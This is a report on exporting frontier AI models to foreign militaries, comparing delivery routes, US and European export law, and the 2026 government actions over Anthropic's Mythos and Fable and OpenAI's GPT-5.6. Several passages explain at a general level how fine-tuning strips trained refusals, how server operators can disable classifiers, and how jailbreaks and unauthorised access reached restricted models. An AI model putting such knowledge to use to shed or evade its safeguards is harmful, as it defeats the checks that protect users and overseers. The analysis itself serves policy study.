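# Exporting Frontier AI Models to Foreign Militaries: Choosing Models and Recipients, Auditing and Limiting Use

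## How a foreign military comes to use a frontier model

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the company put NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a word or a piece of one). Access comes through Daybreak, which *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) describes as a programme for vetted defenders doing authorised work, such as reviewing code and testing fixes. Such an arrangement requires decisions about which model NATO may use, which NATO bodies may use it and for what work, and how OpenAI or the US government would find out if the work changed.

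Exporting frontier AI models to foreign militaries means supplying the most capable general-purpose models to the armed forces, defence ministries and alliance bodies of other states. American companies build most of these models, so most of the export decisions so far have been American. Governments have long experience of controlling arms exports, but a model can reach a foreign user in ways that no weapon can, and the route it takes determines much of what the supplier can later check or undo.

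### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are its core. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The laboratory (the company that develops the model) puts safeguards around the weights to keep the model from helping with certain requests.

Developers train some safeguards into the model's weights. They reward the model for refusing requests such as writing ransomware, and every copy of the weights keeps the tendency to refuse. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller program that reads prompts and answers and blocks or flags those in a forbidden category. Classifiers run alongside the model on the server, so whoever runs the server can tighten, loosen or disable them. A contract can forbid the same uses, but it cannot block them by itself.

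Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A navy might fine-tune a model on its maintenance manuals so that it answers in the navy's own terms. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode the model's trained refusals, so someone who has the weights can also use it to remove those refusals, and may weaken them by accident. Some laboratories sell fine-tuning as a hosted service and can inspect the training examples, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without using that service.

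### Five ways of delivery

To see how the ways of delivering a model differ, suppose a defence ministry has approval to use one to find flaws in its own networks, and one of its units starts using it to look for flaws in a neighbouring country's power grid.

Under hosted access, the model stays on servers run by the laboratory or its cloud partner, and the ministry sends prompts over a network. The unit's requests pass through the laboratory's classifiers, which may block or flag them, and the laboratory can suspend the account the same day. The laboratory may also miss a change in how the unit uses the model, because a request to find flaws in control software looks much the same whoever owns the software, and laboratories often promise large customers that they will not keep or read prompts. NATO's arrangement looks like hosted access, since its usage is measured in tokens per month, as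 is usual for models on a laboratory's own servers, and OpenAI made "preserving visibility and control in deployment" one of the five pillars of its cybersecurity action plan.

The fullest public description of hosted access for a military concerns a domestic customer. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's deal to supply models for classified systems at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI refused to put them on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. OpenAI operates the safeguards and updates the classifiers, its security-cleared staff work alongside the users, and it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI argued that this arrangement lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and that rival laboratories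 had relied on written usage policies instead. The company was describing its own contract during a public dispute over who had the stricter one, but it is right that a supplier that runs the server can monitor use and intervene.

A cloud region inside the recipient's country puts the servers under local law. Vendors sell this as "sovereign cloud", and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that a local partner firm often operates it. The laboratory can still update or withdraw the model as long as the connection stays up and the operator cooperates, but the operator answers to the recipient's government. In the constructed case, the incriminating prompts would be in the operator's logs, and the laboratory would see them only if the contract required the operator to forward them or the system did so automatically. If the laboratory then ordered a shutdown, the government might order the operator to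 keep the model running. Which order prevails depends partly on engineering, because the operator can obey its government if it holds usable weights but may be unable to if it depends on keys held abroad.

In a disconnected installation, the model runs on the recipient's premises or classified network with no live link to the laboratory. Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract of this kind with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's information systems. The system is for a NATO training and analysis centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Breaking Defense reported that it can handle classified work and includes Gemini, Google's family of models. Google advertised that the agency's sensitive data would stay under the agency's direct control. The same isolation means that the supplier receives no prompts, and that an update takes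 effect only when someone carries it in and the recipient installs it. Nobody outside would learn that the unit had turned to the neighbour's grid unless the recipient kept records and showed them.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the laboratory that makes Claude, a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over permitted uses, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Anthropic said it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is inside classified military networks. Anthropic had a strong incentive to argue this, because the designation is meant to guard against sabotage, but the claim is consistent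 with how a closed network works. Secrecy alone does not determine who controls a model, however. OpenAI's deal also covers classified work, and OpenAI says it kept control by keeping the model in a cloud where it runs the safeguards.

A laboratory can go further and transfer the weights themselves, giving the recipient files it can run on any suitable hardware, copy and fine-tune. A disconnected installation also places the weights on the recipient's premises, but inside a system the supplier built and sealed, with a right to use the model and no right to extract it. That difference lasts only until the seal is broken. With the files, the unit in the constructed case could train away any refusal that got in its way, and the supplier could respond only by suing or withholding the next version. A laboratory whose income depends on keeping its weights secret also has a commercial reason to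 avoid transferring them.

Openly published weights need no delivery, since anyone can download them. Meta published its Llama models this way. In 2024 it permitted US national security agencies to use them, and then extended permission to the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2025 *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, by Meta's chief global affairs officer, Kaplan, added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan presented the lack of supplier control as the attraction, because a government can download Llama without passing sensitive data through an outside AI provider, fine-tune it on secret material, host it at various levels of classification and put it on devices in the field. Only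 the licence restricted use to the countries and institutions on Meta's list, so an army outside the list could still download the same files.

The table gives the usual position for each way of delivery, though a contract or a clever design can shift the detail.

| Way of delivery | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the safeguards | Who can push updates | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
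| Hosted access | Laboratory or its cloud partner, within the contract's privacy terms | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory or cloud partner |
| Cloud region in the recipient's country | Local operator; laboratory if the logs reach it | Laboratory, with the operator's cooperation | Laboratory, with the operator's cooperation | Laboratory or operator, unless local law intervenes |
| Disconnected installation | Recipient, and any contractor on site | Recipient, for classifiers; trained refusals stay fixed while the seal holds | Supplier prepares them, recipient installs them | Recipient; supplier only if it built in an expiring licence |
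| Transferred weights | Recipient | Recipient, trained refusals included | Recipient decides whether to take a new version | Recipient |
| Openly published weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy decides | Whoever runs the copy |

Suppliers and exporting governments have reason to prefer the options at the top of this table, while many military customers have reason to prefer those at the bottom. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Pentagon lawyers made the customer's argument against Anthropic, claiming that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" at any time over its views on AI safety. A judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting in August, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a second designation, under a different statute,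 was still before the courts. Whatever the merits of that case, the worry is stronger for a foreign defense ministry, because its supplier answers to another state, which can order a cut-off for reasons unrelated to the ministry's conduct.

A military that worries about losing its supplier can keep others available. Dylan Browne, who heads the NCIA, said that tracking NATO's token use would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. He was talking about cost, but a customer that can change supplier also has less to fear from losing one.

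### The parties and the two routes of supply

Supplying a frontier model to a foreign military can involve the laboratory, the exporting government, the recipient and a cloud host that runs the servers. The exporting government's law determines whether the laboratory may supply a foreign user. The recipient may be a ministry, an armed force or an alliance agency buying for others. Sometimes one company has two of these roles, as Google does when it supplies both Gemini and the servers it runs on.

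The fifth party, the defence integrator, gets too little attention. An integrator builds the software that soldiers and analysts use and puts a model inside it. The best-known example is Palantir, an American company whose systems combine a military's data. Scientific American raised the possibility that Claude, running inside Palantir's systems on classified networks, was sifting intelligence and flagging persons of interest while nobody at Anthropic could tell where analysis ended and targeting began. An integrator may therefore know far more about how a model is used than the laboratory that trained it. Kaplan named nineteen partners that would help bring Llama-based products to allied governments, including Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. An agreement that binds only the laboratory and the recipient would not cover such firms.

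Supply can take one of two routes. In a direct commercial contract, the recipient or its purchasing agency deals with the company, and the exporting government permits or forbids the deal. Google's contract with the NCIA is one example. OpenAI has also dealt directly with allied governments. In April 2026 it briefed Five Eyes allies, along with US federal agencies and state governments, on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it was releasing in tiers to approved users, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By July OpenAI had listed, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), new cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, all set up within about a month.

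In a government-to-government sale, the exporting government acts as an intermediary. Under the American version, Foreign Military Sales, the foreign government signs an agreement with the US government, and the Pentagon then buys the item from the manufacturer and passes it on. The buyer also makes its promises about use and re-transfer (handing the item to someone else) to the US government, which can do more than sue to enforce them. If a frontier model were sold this way, a state could enforce the use limits, whereas a direct contract may leave a company to police a foreign army. But the process is slow. The United States built it around hardware that takes years to deliver, and eight or so partnerships in a month would be very unusual.

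### Why a model is unlike a missile

Several assumptions of arms export control, the obvious template for controlling model exports, fail for models. One is that a state has only as many weapons as it bought, and fewer once it fires some. A state that holds one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more at almost no cost. A thief can also copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

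Running the copies heavily takes a great deal of specialised hardware. NATO's peak monthly figure works out at an average of about 116,000 tokens a second. A recipient with the files but few chips would get far less out of them. Scarce computing power therefore limits use somewhat as a scarce supply of missiles does, but only when use is heavy.

A model's purpose is also harder to determine. An export official can learn most of what a missile can do from its range and payload, but the same model may be used to plan truck repairs and to look for software flaws. Even within one field, offensive and defensive uses can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI offers a specialised model, Daybreak Red, for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation (proving that an attack on a flaw works) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's consent). An intruder would take largely the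 same steps. The user's authorisation makes them defensive, and the model may have no means of checking it.

Frontier models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step cyber simulation in 2 of 10 attempts and that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed it in 7 of 10. The samples are small, but the gap suggests that an official who had judged the older model safe to export would need to reassess the newer one, which a hosted customer might receive without asking. Fast replacement is also partly reassuring for the exporter. While a diverted missile stays about as dangerous as it was, a model copy that a recipient keeps against the supplier's wishes falls behind newer models.

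Finally, both sides can change a model after delivery, the supplier through updates and the recipient through fine-tuning. This differs less from conventional arms than people sometimes suggest, because a modern fighter aircraft also depends on software from its maker. The aircraft needs the maker's spare parts too, and this dependence gives the maker's government leverage over its use for decades. A model on a disconnected server needs no spare parts. Another company can replace the hardware when it wears out, and the weights will run just as well in ten years.

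## When giving access to a model counts as an export

When Google installs Gemini for NATO in Poland, it sends software across a border, which American export law plainly covers. When a NATO analyst in Belgium sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, only text crosses the border. In June 2026, the US government took a new position on whether export law also covers this kind of remote use, without any new statute.

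A laboratory may need a government licence before a foreign military can log in to its model, depending on whether access counts as an export. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, describes the two most important licensing systems. The State Department controls weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and their US Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, commercial products with military applications, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and their Commerce Control List. An American product on neither list is still subject to the EAR, and Commerce can require a licence for it because of its user or intended use. An ITAR item needs State's approval or a specific exemption even when the buyer is a close ally, while an unlisted dual-use product can go to most countries without a licence.

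Both systems were designed before frontier models existed. Supplying a model to a foreign military can involve the weights, access to a running model, the model's outputs and help from the laboratory's engineers. A deal may need a licence for the engineers' help even if it needs none for the weights.

### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Sending a file of weights to a server abroad is an export under either system, so the dispute is over whether the file is a controlled item. The Munitions List has no entry for general-purpose models, but it does cover software made specifically for the weapons on it, which would include a version of a model built for a missile's guidance system. The status of a general model trained on controlled weapons data is less clear, because its weights may contain data that nobody can read directly but a prompt can extract.

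On the dual-use side, the United States once controlled model weights by name. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the EAR within Commerce, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's preamble cites an intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military applications, support offensive cyber operations and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

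The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List for the weights of certain closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations because the bureau considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for performance. Ten thousand AI chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many operations.

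The threshold could also rise without any decision by the bureau. The entry exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer be controlled. The drafters evidently saw little point in requiring a license to export a model when a foreign army could already download one as good.

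The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. But organisations with headquarters in the United States or eighteen favoured partners could receive weights without applying for a licence if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The least favoured group was Macau and 23 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and also Cyprus, an EU member. Everyone else, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, fell in between. Buyers in this middle group could get chips up to a quota, but the bureau said it would review licence applications for weights with a presumption of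 denial. The formal policy on weights was therefore the same for an Israeli buyer as for a Chinese one.

Because the rule sorted recipients by the location of their headquarters and did not distinguish between civilian and military recipients, it would have produced odd results for NATO. Poland was not among the eighteen countries, so its defence ministry would have faced a presumption of refusal. But the NCIA, NATO's purchasing agency for information systems, has its headquarters in Belgium and could arguably have put the same model weights on a secure server in Bydgoszcz, Poland, without applying for a licence.

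The control also covered the weights of models trained outside the United States on chips under American jurisdiction. It continued to apply after fine-tuning, so an ally that adapted a controlled model could not have passed it on freely. But it did not cover use of a hosted model. The rule's guidelines for data centres allowed customers' software to send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and would have forbidden this only if Washington applied the same restriction to computers in the United States.

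Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced two days before the deadline of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the department's reason, that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", and the European Commission's complaint that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that Commerce did so on 19 November 2026, which ended the controls on weights.

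An American laboratory that wants to give a general-purpose model's weights to an allied army no longer faces an export control written specifically for weights. The Commerce Department can still restrict the transfer through a letter to the company or a control based on the end user, and a specialised model may fall under another entry on the export control list.

### Access to a running model

For years Commerce held that remote use of software is not an export. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer who uses software on someone else's server, without receiving source code or technology, has received no export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the bureau still has them on its website. The bureau reasoned similarly about rented computing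 capacity. It advised that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In June 2026 Commerce took the opposite view in a letter to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. The letter classed API access to the models as a "release" and required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have them. This was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce lifted the requirement within three weeks. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) mentions earlier letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, and describes the Anthropic letter as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

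Commerce cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the bureau demand a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Both provisions presuppose an item and an export, and Commerce treated the model as the item and letting a foreigner use it as the export.

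Mayer Brown questioned both steps. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology, and Commerce did not name anything that Mythos or Fable was necessary for. This matters because the letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The EAR counts a disclosure to them as an export (a "deemed export") only if it discloses technology or source code. If a model is merely a program that people run, the letter had no obvious legal basis for covering them. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before models like these existed.

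On access, critics can cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau authority over remote access to controlled items. The bill had not become law by November 2026, and WilmerHale reports that the bureau had advocated its passage, presumably because it doubted that it already had this authority. This is not conclusive, since agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, and an advisory opinion does not stop the bureau from changing its position. But Commerce would find it awkward to enforce the new reading while the old one is still on its website.

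The scope of the letter is harder to defend. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet Commerce relied on it to require a licence for every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". Read literally, the letter restricted even the Royal Navy's access because of a risk from Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk had a factual basis in the models' reported offensive capabilities, and the government could argue that a Chinese intelligence service might gain access through an account in London.

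The section on emerging technologies has no such country limit, but according to Cremean it requires officials to weigh how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. Before the directive, she thought many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

The courts may never settle the matter. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. Commerce then lifted the controls on 30 June, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Cremean also argues that courts usually defer to the executive on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies.

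The effect on military customers depends on how broadly Commerce would apply this idea. Mayer Brown describes a broad reading, under which any foreign use of a hosted model could need a licence, and a narrower one, under which the bureau was concerned only with models that have offensive cyber capabilities. The firm suggests that the bureau could remove the doubt by publishing technical parameters in the Commerce Control List, under a category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access does not do this because it covers chips rather than models.

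Access alone is less of a problem under the ITAR. Logging in to a model exports nothing on the Munitions List unless the model is itself a defence article, but the text the model returns may contain something on the list.

### Outputs that are technical data

The ITAR define technical data by content, as information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the definition therefore covers a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The EAR's definition of technology, which applies to dual-use items, is also based on content.

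The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce technical data covered by the Munitions List. Working with an expert who had classified items for the State Department, it put straightforward questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of the list. The test does not establish that the answers were correct, because nobody built anything from them. Outsiders also cannot check the classifications, because the institute withheld the categories for safety. The result is fair evidence that the legal problem exists, but it gives little indication of how common the problem is.

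Just Security gives several reasons why developers often cannot defend themselves by arguing that a model learned from public sources, even though both the EAR and the ITAR exclude public information. The ITAR exclusion covers only certain channels, such as bookshops and libraries, so a fact on a public website may be exempt under the EAR but not under the ITAR. Giving an answer to one user also does not publish it to the world. And a model can combine scattered public facts into something that nobody had published. This last problem will persist because combining scattered facts is much of what customers pay for.

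An export also requires an exporter, who bears the liability. Just Security concludes that for a closed model, the exporter is the company that developed it and gave the user access, since the user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

Selling to a vetted military removes part of this difficulty, because the laboratory knows who its customer is and roughly where the customer's people are, which it cannot know about an anonymous user with a false location. But an ITAR authorisation normally describes the data it covers, and nobody can predict everything a model will write for an air force. Checking each answer is also impractical, because an expert can take hours to classify one piece of information. An authorisation for a model would probably have to specify subjects and uses instead.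 Just Security found that neither State nor Commerce had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

### Engineers' help as a defence service

The ITAR also control "defence services", which cover helping foreign persons to design, develop, test, maintain, modify, operate or use a defence article, as well as military training of foreign forces. This applies wherever the help is given, so an engineer in California who helps a foreign officer over a video call may be performing a defence service. The State Department has long interpreted the rules to mean that assistance can be a defence service even if it draws only on public information.

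Whether a laboratory's help is controlled therefore depends on what the help is for. A laboratory that opens a standard account for a foreign defence ministry and shows its staff how to summarise documents is not assisting with any defence article. If the laboratory tailors the model to diagnose faults in the ministry's fighter aircraft, it is helping to maintain a defence article and would probably need the State Department's approval. This usually takes the form of a technical assistance agreement, which must be in place before the work starts. Much military work falls between these examples. A model adapted to analyse intelligence, for instance, may never be used with a weapon. In July 2024 the State Department proposed new entries on the Munitions List for intelligence and military assistance to foreign governments, partly because the existing definition covers such work poorly.

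The EAR have no general counterpart. Commerce mainly controls items, and it restricts only a limited set of activities by Americans, such as support for weapons of mass destruction or for the military intelligence services of certain countries.

These rules apply to whoever does the work, which may be a defence integrator such as Palantir rather than the laboratory. If a laboratory placed staff alongside an allied force's users, as OpenAI does at the Pentagon, those staff would risk performing a defence service whenever a user asked for help with a weapon.

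### The European rules and the Wassenaar list

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union, so a French company that gives an Egyptian ministry access to a folder of controlled files exports them even if nobody downloads anything. That definition comes closer to covering hosted access than the American bureau's old opinions did. But the regulation applies only to listed items and to unlisted ones with certain end uses, and the list as updated in 2025 had no entry for model weights. For unlisted items, the military end-use clause concerns countries under an arms embargo, so it would rarely affect a sale to an ally. Member states license military equipment separately, under national laws and a shared set of criteria.

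Britain kept a similar dual-use system after it left the EU, alongside its own military list. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the American deemed export, so letting a Polish officer read controlled technology in a London office is ordinarily not an export.

Both lists draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and control them through their own laws. The arrangement has concentrated on identifiable goods and technologies, and it has no established category for general-purpose models. Adding an entry requires consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block one. The closest existing entry covers systems specially designed to generate, deliver or command "intrusion software", with exclusions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. A general-purpose model that is good at writing exploits was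 not specially designed to do so. A specialised model such as OpenAI's Daybreak Red comes closer, though many of its users would be doing the excluded work. If Washington revived its theory about access, it would therefore mainly constrain American laboratories, and a European laboratory could keep serving the same armies.

### Hard cases

Suppose a British naval officer, posted as a liaison to an American headquarters in Virginia, uses a hosted model through the command's account. If the officer asks about a sonar system and the model returns technical data, the ITAR treat this as an export to the United Kingdom, even though nothing has left the country. An exemption for transfers by the US government would probably cover it if the command had authorised the access, but the laboratory may not know that a foreigner is using the account. Under the June directive, the officer would have needed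 a licence to use the model at all. Companies that handle controlled technology already manage this risk among their foreign staff with technology control plans, which combine personnel screening, access limits and logging. Just Security recommends these plans to laboratories, and a headquarters could adopt something similar for its liaison officers.

When a NATO body in Belgium queries a model on servers in Virginia, each login is an export of the model under the June theory but not under the old advisory opinions. Either way, the model's answers leave the United States. Most answers to code review requests will not be technical data, but an answer about a missile battery's software could include some. The recipients would be staff from many of NATO's 32 members, so an authorisation that named only Belgium would not cover most of them.

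ITAR applies more clearly when American engineers travel to an allied capital and fine-tune a model on the ally's targeting data so that it picks out artillery targets from drone footage. Their work is a defence service because it helps a foreign force use its weapons. This is true even though the base model is on no control list, the data belongs to the ally and only the engineers crossed a border. The new weights might also be a defence article, because the engineers trained them for directing fire.

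The law is much less settled if the ally's own programmers do the job with a hosted fine-tuning tool and ask the model for advice when they get stuck. They get much the same help from the model as they would from an American engineer, but the drafters of the ITAR had no reason to consider whether such help counts as assistance from the laboratory.

Downloading published weights needs no licence, since the EAR generally exclude published software and technology. This exclusion does not depend on the rescinded Diffusion Rule, and the current administration seems content with it. Its voluntary review framework for new AI models reportedly leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. A foreign army can therefore download Llama and fine-tune it for targeting without US government approval. If it hires one of Meta's American partners to do the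 fine-tuning, that partner needs the State Department's approval, even though the model files are the same.

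## Case-by-case approval: the record of 2026

Under case-by-case approval, a government decides on each model, customer or release separately and publishes no lasting criteria for its decisions. In ordinary export licensing, officials also review applications one at a time, but they work from published lists of items and countries, so a buyer can usually predict the answer. Norway's defence ministry, for instance, could have looked up Norway in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 to find out what security its data centre would need, but in 2026 it had no comparable rule to consult. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the Trump administration's AI policy as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

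The interventions concerned models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. None singled out foreign militaries. The strictest, in June, covered every foreign national, including civilians and military personnel from allied countries. Allied militaries that wanted these models depended on decisions officials made mostly with commercial customers in mind.

### April: the White House opposes wider access to Mythos

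Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in early April and considered it too dangerous for general release. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the company gave the model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Later that month, Anthropic proposed admitting roughly 70 more, for a total of about 120, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). The White House told the company that it disagreed with the proposal.

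The best-reported reason for the White House's opposition was a shortage of computing power. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite the Journal's unnamed sources, who said officials feared that Anthropic could not serve more customers without impairing the government's own use of Mythos. Security may have been another reason. A small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and a White House official spoke of balancing innovation and security, though the reports do not connect the two.

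Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was itself seeking wider access to Mythos when officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. By the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, it was also exploring an executive order to bring Anthropic back into federal use, even though the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court.

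The argument about computing power is harder for an ally to answer than the worry about leaks, because a defence ministry can tighten its own security but can do nothing about a shortage of chips in the United States. While the shortage lasts, the ministry competes with the exporting government for the same chips.

The objection did not hold back Glasswing for long. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June. That total matches Anthropic's stated plan, reported in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the first 50 or so. It is unclear whether the White House had changed its mind or Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The company heard the April objection in private conversations, and the reports mention no binding order.

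### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. Anthropic routes certain cybersecurity and biology questions from Fable to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, though its statement mentions no deadline.

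Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable for every customer, which it said was necessary to ensure compliance. A service with hundreds of millions of users presumably has no quick way to check their nationalities. For two weeks, American hospitals and the German air force alike had no access to the two models, though Anthropic's other models stayed available to both.

Commerce relied on the contested theory that access to a model is an export, and did not publish its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. ChinaTalk reported that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concern about a jailbreak had apparently prompted the letter.

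Anthropic thought the concern was misplaced. The technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, frontier laboratories could hardly release anything.

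This account comes from the restricted company. Officials had given it only verbal evidence and may have known more than they told it. But if the account is right, the letter denied foreign users an ability they could get the same evening from OpenAI. Nationality was also an odd criterion for this risk, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Commerce probably used nationality because export law was the fastest power it had, and export law mainly concerns foreigners.

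### Partial clearance and the staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that its work on the risks had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz, who reported on the letter, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The list reportedly had more than 100 organisations, all American. In August, De Mooy (2026) put the number at roughly 100 in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* and noted that the government had published no criteria for getting on the list.

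Fable 5 remained off, so the less guarded model came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than the safeguards. By the same reasoning, they could favour a vetted allied military, whose identity and purpose are easier to establish than an anonymous subscriber's. But in his letter, as Bloomberg reported it, Lutnick does not mention allied governments.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after a shutdown that De Mooy counts as nineteen days. Axios reported that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again at its discretion. A foreign ministry that relied on either model after that had to plan for losing access again, perhaps with as little warning as the first time.

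OpenAI's next model went through a similar process without a formal order. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June, but at the government's request it released a preview to a small group of partners instead. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had told the government about the partners' participation, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Wingrove and Metz, however, reported that the government had approved the partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress article.

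The think tank argues that the Anthropic letter was an implicit threat, so OpenAI could not really refuse. The request became public two weeks after the letter, which supports this argument, although OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government for other reasons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

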